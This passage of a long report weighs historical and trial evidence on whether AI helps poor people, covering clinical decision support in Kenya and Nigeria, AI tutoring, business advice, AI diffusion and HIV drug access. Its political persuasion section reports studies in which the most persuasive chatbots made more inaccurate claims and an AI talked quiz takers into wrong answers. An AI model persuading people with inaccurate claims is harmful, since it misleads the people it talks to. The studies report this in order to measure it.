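This supports Amodei's hope that free information weakens bad rulers, but it also supports the objection that rulers can block that information. Voters who lost confidence in government also did not always turn to better politicians. In Europe, the spread of mobile internet helped populist parties but not the rest of the opposition.

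### Saving the ozone layer

In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace the toxic gases in refrigerators. CFCs were a successful technological fix, but in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and later amendments banned them almost completely.

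The Montreal Protocol has removed about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls from use. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and even more skilled chemists could not recover those already released.

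New technology made the agreement much easier. Companies such as DuPont developed substitutes, and switching turned out to be cheap. The economist Scott Barrett explained the treaty's success with estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore had no reason to hold out, unlike most countries deciding whether to cut carbon dioxide.

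Poorer countries had less reason to act, so the Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Monitoring also mattered. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

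Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well. Solving one side effect of refrigeration had created another, but governments already had an institution that could deal with it.

### Nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it directly from the air. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to turn it into ammonia, and Carl Bosch scaled the process up for the chemical company BASF, which opened a factory in 1913. Most of the world's nitrogen fertiliser now comes from this process.

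In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that nitrogen fertilizer made by the Haber-Bosch process fed about 48% of the world's people. They compared actual harvests with what farmers could have grown without it. People would have eaten less meat and farmed more land without the process, so this does not mean that half of humanity would otherwise have starved. Still, few inventions have supported more lives, and the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution depended on this fertilizer.

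Crops absorb only about half of the nitrogen that farmers add to fields. Much of the rest washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen, and fish leave or suffocate. In a 2008 review, Robert Diaz and Rutger Rosenberg counted more than 400 of these dead zones. Some nitrogen also escapes as nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The process used to make nitrogen fertilizer also let Germany go on making explosives in the First World War after the British navy cut off its supply of nitrate from Chile.

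There is no cheap substitute for nitrogen, so a ban like the one on CFCs would be disastrous. Farmers can use it more carefully, but they pay for the extra effort while people downstream get the cleaner water. From the 1980s, Danish law limited how much fertiliser and manure farmers could spread, and excess nitrogen fell from about 170 kilograms a hectare to less than 100 over three decades without a fall in farm output. Other countries could do the same with existing technology. AI could calculate exactly how much nitrogen each field needs, which would help most where wasted fertiliser costs the farmer money.

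### Power and Progress

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from a thousand years of such history that new technology does not automatically benefit most people. In their view, gains have been widely shared only when technology made workers more useful and workers had enough power to claim a share. They call this countervailing power, meaning trade unions, elections and protest movements that can stand up to employers and governments.

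Their condition about usefulness depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose 10 weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day. If a better loom lets each of them make 20 yards, hiring an eleventh adds 20 yards, so the owner wants more weavers and may have to pay them more. If a machine instead makes 200 yards with 2 people watching it, output per worker rises tenfold, to 100 yards, but a third person would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire more people or raise wages.

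The cotton gin made enslaved field workers more valuable, but they had no power to claim a share of the gain. In medieval England, lords and monasteries often owned the mills, took much of the gain and sometimes stopped peasants from grinding their own grain by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson see the later nineteenth century as a turning point because railways and new industries created many kinds of jobs, and workers won the vote and the right to form unions. They think something similar happened in rich countries after 1945, and that automation and weaker unions have undone part of it in the United States since about 1980.

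Critics reply that long-run growth has done far more for workers than any struggle over how income is divided. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey emphasises that income per person in rich countries has risen about thirtyfold since 1800. A rough calculation supports her. British workers received around half of national income in 1840, so taking all of it would have about doubled their incomes, whereas real wages have risen at least tenfold since then. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

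The dates also fit poorly with Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on workers' power. British wages began rising in the 1840s, but Parliament did not extend the vote to many working men until 1867 or fully legalise trade unions until 1871. In Allen's model, capital accumulation alone is enough to start wages rising. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income did not fall in the first half of the nineteenth century, there is even less for a theory of power to explain.

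Countervailing power better explains changes that wage figures mostly miss. Unions and voters helped to shorten the working day and get children out of factories. It also helps explain who chose the direction of research. Public and charitable funders paid to breed the rice and wheat varieties because the people who needed them couldn't have. The critics seem right about where most of the gains came from, but Acemoglu and Johnson explain more convincingly who had to wait for them and who never received any.

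### How far the cases carry over

In all these cases, people had to add something to the invention before it did much good. Sometimes it was mostly money, as with British towns and factories. Eradicating smallpox took a better vaccine and many people willing to go door to door, and protecting the ozone layer took a treaty. Technology did the most harm where it served the purposes of a group with power over others, such as slaveholders or the Nazi leadership.

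AI could supply some of these additions itself. It might have designed a heat-stable vaccine decades earlier, or spotted outbreaks in India without 130,000 searchers. It would have helped less with the 1966 vote, when governments hesitated over the cost and doubted that eradication was possible, although better forecasts might have changed a few minds.

A more important difference is that earlier machines did not replace human judgement. The pause in Allen's model ended because looms needed people to tend them, so capitalists who bought more looms had to compete for workers. If full automation ends that effect, as Trammell and Patel expect, the most reassuring part of the British record, the eventual rise in wages, will not apply.

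But replacing people can also remove a reason for oppressing them. Planters enslaved people for their labour, and sharecroppers later took the slaves' place. When mechanical cotton pickers spread through the South after the Second World War, landowners no longer needed the sharecroppers and had less reason to keep them from leaving. Many sharecroppers lost their livelihoods and moved to northern cities. A ruler with robots would have less reason to please the population, but also less reason to force it to work.

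The German evidence on propaganda may understate the danger from AI. Radio backfired in some towns because everyone heard the same message, including those it disgusted. An AI that talked to each person separately could keep the ugliest claims for people likely to accept them. But citizens with their own AI could check what they heard, which a radio listener in 1933 could hardly do.

Counting the successes and failures among cases like these also can't give us odds. Historians write about the cotton gin and smallpox because the results were dramatic, not because they are typical. Thousands of inventions, such as the zip and the tin opener, made life slightly easier but never became case studies, and many failed projects left no records. Even a fair sample of the past can mislead. By 1966 four attempts to eradicate diseases had failed and the head of the WHO believed that eradication was impossible,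 but the last natural case of smallpox occurred 11 years later.

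## Controlled trials of AI in clinics, schools, small businesses and politics

Historical records can show that living standards rose after an invention appeared, but seldom how much of the rise it caused. Controlled trials are better at measuring this. If clinics that use AI have healthier patients than clinics that don't, the reason might be that their managers are better organised, which may also be why they bought the AI. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the AI. If the trial is large enough, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a later difference probably comes from the AI.

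These trials are also the most direct test of Toyama's amplification thesis. If technology magnifies the abilities people already have, those who were most capable to begin with should gain the most from AI.

### AI advice in clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. While an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing.

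*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Of these clinicians' patients, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Several authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

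A later trial at the same clinics measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

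The adjustment probably changes the direction of the result because the lottery assigned officers, not patients, and the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

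The AI itself cost 4 cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, which works out to $8 per failure prevented. That excludes computers and staff, but the AI would still be a bargain if the estimate is right. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

As in the first study, doctors who read the notes preferred those written with AI. A trial in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that this kind of evidence overstates the benefits of AI. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading an AI system's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated each patient without using the AI. For the 491 patients seen after the researchers fixed a fault in the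 procedure, the doctor then graded both plans without being told which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said the AI had helped. The doctors saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI changed that figure by less than one percentage point. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%. But when academic doctors judged the plans of 59 patients from the written notes alone, they thought AI had cut the share with errors by 16 percentage points.

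The academic doctors were more highly trained, so they may have noticed long-term risks that the clinic doctors missed. But the laboratory test results were also mixed. With AI, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The AI therefore did little to close the gap between these workers and a doctor. Abaluck and colleagues also mention an earlier Nigerian trial, without AI, in which adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' health.

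Patients who consult AI directly face a similar problem. In a trial published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked roughly 1,300 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in imagined medical cases. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. Participants who used AI often left out important symptoms or misread the answers. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses this trial, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

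### AI tutors in schools

Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI tutoring in nine secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, pupils aged about 15 who had won places by lottery worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in teacher-supervised after-school English sessions. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than pupils who had lost the lottery, and 0.21 higher on the ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions. The programme cost about $48 a pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9.

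De Simone and colleagues equate the test gain with up to two years of ordinary schooling. The figure is that high partly because pupils in Nigeria learn so little in an ordinary year. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the trial can't separate the AI's effect from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. Only 64% of the pupils offered tutoring and 50% of the others took the final test. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for the missing pupils, but it halved when they left out the largest school.

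Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone that avoided the problem of extra lessons by giving every class four mathematics lessons a week. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, half of which used the company's Gemini model in two of those lessons for eight weeks. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google helped run this test of its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the exams without knowing who had used Gemini.

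In both countries, pupils who were already doing well gained more. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, and some of their poorer classmates had hardly used a computer before. The Sierra Leone results imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. Eighth-grade classes improved a good deal, but seventh-grade classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Reading ability made no clear difference, which is a little surprising for a tutor that teaches through text, though pupils worked in pairs.

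Google says the programme was "not a technological fix". Teachers planned every lesson and led the discussion afterwards, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. The company wants future versions to help weaker pupils most, but doesn't expect better AI to achieve this by itself.

AI tutoring can also make students do worse. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a trial with 2,379 students at a large American university. Among classes taking the same course, students with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participated much less in online coursework. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for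 this was weaker.

In a trial with about a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks on practice problems by 48%. But in a later exam without the chatbot, these pupils scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. They had been using it to get answers. A version that gave hints instead raised practice marks even more and did not lower exam marks.

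Researchers at Stanford reviewed 52 trials and similar studies of AI in education in November 2026. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), they found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations and practice than when it did their work, but that neither use helped consistently. The African results are therefore encouraging but may not be typical. More evidence should follow, because J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a large trial in Ghana of Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use for an hour a week.

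### Business advice and weather forecasts

The trial most relevant to poverty tested whether AI could raise the incomes of small business owners. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 of them in Kenya and gave about half of them an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the rest a standard business guide. After about five months, the adviser had made no difference to average revenue and profit. But with it, businesses that were doing well at the start did about 15% better, while those that were doing badly did about 8% worse.

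Suppose a strong business earned 100 and a weak one 40. With these effects they would earn 115 and about 37, widening the gap from 60 to 78. This is worse for the weaker business than simple amplification, which would have raised its earnings. The results for the two halves are less certain than the average result because each half includes fewer people, and Otis and colleagues treat the difference between the halves as suggestive.

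The researchers first thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. For example, an AI adviser may tell a struggling café owner to cut prices, advertise and add new dishes. An experienced owner is more likely to see that cutting prices would wipe out the profit.

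In 250 villages in Telangana, India, Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested what happened when farmers were told weeks ahead when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. The forecast came from an older statistical method rather than AI. The trial shows that farmers act on a forecast they trust, so AI would help to the extent that it makes forecasts better or cheaper. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, but as a national programme rather than a trial. Salar reports in *World Bank Urges Developing Nations to Embrace AI* that the bank credits advanced forecasting with reducing costs for Indian farmers.

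Forecasts may help the poorest people less. Labourers who own no land have no planting to adjust, and they may lose work if farmers plant less after an unfavourable forecast.

### Testing the amplification thesis

The tutoring and business trials support the thesis. The stronger pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone gained more, as did the stronger businesses in Kenya, and the less advantaged students at the American university seem to have lost more. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), another experiment, examined the reasons for such gaps among 318 university students. Those from higher-ranked universities and those who already knew more about the subject tended to score higher after using AI. Much of their advantage was associated with how they used it, since they were more likely to try problems themselves first and to check and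 correct the AI's answers.

Other trials have found the reverse. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as drafting a press release, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced better work, and the weaker writers improved most. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study suggesting that a little mathematics practice with AI might also help struggling middle school pupils.

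*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that these findings differ because the effect of AI depends on the "judgement burden", meaning how much users have to judge for themselves whether the AI is right. AI should help stronger students most when students have to check the material themselves, but it should also help weaker ones when a tutor checks it first. The business results fit this idea because owners had to work out which advice suited their shop. The writing results fit too, because ChatGPT gave people a nearly finished press release and most could see that it was good enough.

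Toyama's thesis is therefore probably right for a chatbot that tells people what they could do, but less so for a machine that does the job. A superintelligence would presumably do many more jobs from start to finish, so the gap between skilled and unskilled users might shrink. But the writing trial measured the quality of people's work, not what they learned or earned. Weaker writers who produce better press releases with AI may not keep benefiting if their employer decides the AI can write them alone.

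The thesis also concerns access to AI, which these trials mostly can't test because the researchers supplied it. De Simone and colleagues picked schools that already had computer labs, and Penda's clinics are private and urban. The trials did not include people without a school, a clinic or a phone. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI's benefits are "not automatic" for countries that lack electricity, internet connections and skills.

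### Political persuasion and mediation

Toyama thinks that technology magnifies intentions as well as abilities, and trials of political chatbots test this claim. In the largest trial, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. A conversation of about nine minutes moved people's views by around 9 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

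The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the methods that worked best, the shift in opinion rose to about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. But about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the whole experiment. The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and they seem to have become less accurate as they gave more. Tailoring the argument to the person added very little.

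With extra training, a model small enough to run on a good laptop persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. A small opposition party could therefore afford this kind of persuasion as easily as a government could. That is better than a monopoly, but voters might then hear inaccurate claims from every side.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar trials before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trial, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Chatbots could therefore persuade people in whichever direction their operators chose, as the thesis predicts.

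Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came close to testing this in 2025 with an online quiz that paid people for correct answers. An AI model talked quiz takers into both right and wrong answers more often than human persuaders did, and quiz takers earned less when it argued for wrong answers. The human persuaders earned bonuses for succeeding but had no special training, so AI could still be no better than skilled salesmen. A quiz answer also matters much less to people than their vote or their savings.

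AI can persuade people with accurate claims. In a 2024 trial by Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the AI's claims rated almost all of them true. In this trial, the people who benefited were those who had started further from the truth. But they had agreed to the conversation, and a government that depends on a conspiracy theory has no reason to offer its citizens conversations like these.

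AI can also help people who disagree find a position they share. In a 2024 study with more than 5,000 people in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, participants each wrote down their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group those predicted to rank highest. Members criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

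Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's revised statements gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group. This is the best evidence that AI could help with the kind of bargaining failure that Fearon described. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and the AI didn't check whether anyone's claims were true. Nobody in the groups stood to lose money or power from an agreement, as a dictator negotiating with his opponents would.

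### What trials leave out

All of these trials used models that are now old. GPT-4o, which advised the clinical officers in Kenya, is far weaker than the AI available in December 2026. A better model might find more of the officers' mistakes, but it can't help if they ignore it. When the tool in Kenya issued a red warning, reviewers judged the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of cases, yet officers followed it fully in only about 20%. In Kano, the AI's feedback improved when it received the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. A stronger model would still need a person or a robot to examine the patient.

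The trials were also short, lasting from a few minutes to a few months. A 14-day follow-up can show whether a fever has gone, but not whether spotting high blood pressure prevented a stroke ten years later. Harm can also take time to appear, for example if clinicians who rely on AI gradually lose their skills.

A small trial can also mislead about what would happen if everyone had the same technology. A café that gets good advice may earn more by taking customers from the café across the road, but if both get it, their combined profit may hardly change. Better schooling could have similar limits, because pupils competing for a fixed number of office jobs can't all get one, especially if AI is doing more of the office work. No trial has included enough of an economy to measure these effects.

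Researchers also can't randomly assign superintelligence to some countries, or robot police to some dictatorships. The persuasion experiments show how a chatbot can change an opinion, but not whether a regime would fall if its subjects changed their minds.

There is no comparable trial for ecological collapse, because researchers have no second climate to use as a control, but they can test smaller measures. In Peru, Tara Slough and colleagues randomly chose indigenous communities to receive satellite alerts of forest clearing, along with training and pay for patrols. Those communities lost less forest than the others in the first year. But loggers who leave one area may move to another, and researchers who measure forest loss only in the communities they study would miss the clearing elsewhere.

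## What has reached poor countries so far: access to AI and to medicine

AI has spread to middle-income countries much faster than earlier technologies did, but the available figures suggest that few people in the poorest countries use it. New medicines have often taken a decade or more to reach the poor. A recent HIV drug has reached them faster, though only a small share of the people who could benefit have received it.

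### What the World Bank expects

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. These countries are short of doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, and training enough of them could take generations. With AI, less qualified people might do some of that work now. The bank says governments first have to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

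In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Cheap, narrow tools can work despite some of these limits. One phone app works offline and diagnosed diseased crop leaves better than agricultural advisers did. Other tools answer questions by voice over a basic phone.

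Tools built for rich countries often work badly elsewhere. A British model for sorting suspected Covid patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A system that screens for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in the pictures it was trained on.

The bank's growth figures are more modest than its slogan. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. After ten years at those rates, output would be about 26% higher than without AI in advanced economies and 8% higher in developing ones. Rich countries have more office work for AI to do, but about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity gains exists because they use AI more widely. That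 part could shrink if poorer countries caught up in their use of AI.

The evidence behind the hopes is also thin. The bank's researchers examined 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 17 measured AI's effect on patients' health, or on the quality or efficiency of care, in places with few resources. The bank also counts the Telangana monsoon trial among AI's successes, although the forecast used in the trial didn't come from AI.

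### Who uses AI

The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But in April 2025, only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 25% in high-income countries, and many people in low-income countries don't use the internet at all.

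Microsoft publishes more recent estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The figures below come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The Global North is roughly the rich, industrialised countries, and the Global South the developing ones.

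| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use is growing at nearly the same rate in the global North and South. Because the North started higher, the gap that Microsoft emphasises is widening, but the ratio has barely changed. If the South keeps adding about three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's present level in roughly four years, a much shorter lag than the internet's.

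Microsoft bases these averages on data its own products send back, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so its estimates are probably weakest where few people own a computer. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, which analyzed a week of conversations with Claude, found that use per working-age person was about four times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries. In the middle-income group, 48% of use was for computing work and 24% for teaching. The analysis left out low-income countries because they had too few conversations to study.

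Fan and Nguyen (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, used similar data to estimate the labour costs that AI saves. In developing economies, nearly all the savings came from a small group of professionals, as Toyama's amplification thesis would predict.

Income alone may not determine how much a country uses AI, though. Anthropic reported that a country with 1% more income per person tends to have 0.7% more Claude use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. If he is right, some countries could use AI considerably more without first getting richer.

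Data centres are far more concentrated than users. The world's 24 poorest economies hold less than 0.1% of capacity, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). This matters less for everyday access than it might seem, because computing power is easy to trade across borders, in the World Bank's view. A clinic in Malawi can use a machine in Ireland, but it then depends on a foreign company, and somebody has to pay for the connection. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in many poorer countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget. Text conversations need very little data, but video and medical images need much more.

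### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Amodei is most confident about discovery, and AI has made some progress there. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests whether it is safe, Phase II whether it seems to work, and Phase III whether it still works in a much larger group. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for drugs that AI-focused companies had discovered, and found that 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 (40%) in Phase II.

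The usual rates between 2011 and 2020 were about 52% and 29%, according to the American industry group BIO. Drugs then passed Phase III 58% of the time and regulatory review 91% of the time. If AI-discovered drugs matched those later rates, their overall chance of reaching patients would be

0.88 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 19%

compared with about 8% for drugs in general. More than doubling the success rate would be a big improvement, but ten drugs are far too few to establish it. The true Phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some of the companies also chose targets that biologists already understood well, which makes success likelier whoever designs the molecule.

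The Phase I result is firmer, and suggests that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Success in Phase II depends more on researchers' understanding of the disease, which is limited by the missing data and slow experiments that Amodei describes.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the drug. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people. The disease also mostly affects older people and isn't a leading cause of death in the poorest countries. A compound that a team at MIT designed with generative AI is closer to those countries' needs.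 It cleared drug-resistant gonorrhoea in mice.

The AI biology results of autumn 2026 are at an even earlier stage. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. If the agents found the system largely alone, that would support Amodei's view that more intelligence can speed up such discoveries. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

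In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. A protein must bind to its target before it can become a drug, but most proteins that bind never become drugs.

### Lenacapavir, from trial to clinic

Lenacapavir is an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. The American company Gilead developed it before today's AI existed. In a 2024 trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the roughly 2,100 young women and girls who received it caught HIV, compared with 55 of the about 3,200 who were given daily pills. UNAIDS (2026), the United Nations programme on HIV, puts its effectiveness at 96% or more.

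The price fell quickly. Gilead's version of the HIV prevention drug costs about $28,000 a year in the United States, while the generic version costs $40. WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* reports that Gilead licensed six manufacturers to make the drug royalty-free eight months before regulators approved Gilead's own version. The licences cover 120 countries. The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, about 17 months after the American approval. allAfrica's *A Historic Year for HIV Prevention. A Dangerous Year for HIV Funding* gives the usual delay as five to ten years.

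Branded doses had arrived earlier. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that Eswatini received them only five months after the approval. The United States and the Global Fund, which pays for treating and preventing HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, were buying them from Gilead. Gilead says it sells them at no profit but does not disclose the price, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*.

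Delivery has been slower. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) found that eight African countries had started about 11,000 people on the drug by April 2026. By the end of November the total was 189,000 people in ten countries, with just over half of those people in South Africa. The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026) sets a target of 3 million people by the end of 2028, so the programme has reached about 6% of its goal.

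Several small practical obstacles together make access harder. People need two days of pills with their first injection, and only Gilead can supply the pills until early 2027. South Africa's regulator had not yet registered any generic version when the first shipment arrived in Zambia. Clinics have to test people for HIV before the first injection and bring them back six months later for the second. South Africa's first group was not due for second injections until December 2026, so nobody knows yet how many will return.

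Even the target is low. UNAIDS modelling suggested that meeting an earlier target of 2 million people would prevent only 50,000 of a potential 3.8 million infections, according to Health-e News' *Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot Priced At $40* (2025). The effect also depends on who gets the drug. The same modelling found that offering it to 58% of the people at highest risk in the Philippines, about 2% of the population, could prevent 45% of new infections there. Doctors Without Borders complains that the licences exclude countries with around a quarter of the world's new infections. The Citizen's *HIV prevention breakthrough reaches 120 countries* notes that the rollout plans left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, where volunteers took part in trials of the drug.

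The main difficulty is finding people at risk, testing them and keeping them in care, which takes staff, rather than paying for the drug. Supplying three million people at $40 each would cost $120 million a year. The older daily pills also cost about $40 a year, yet only 18% of the people who could benefit from preventive drugs have access to them, according to Habershon in *Landmark deal paves way for cheaper HIV protection jab*.

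### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid pays for many of those staff. In July 2025 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that international health aid would fall by 21% that year. The United States alone was cutting more than $9 billion, about 75 times the yearly cost of generic lenacapavir for 3 million people.

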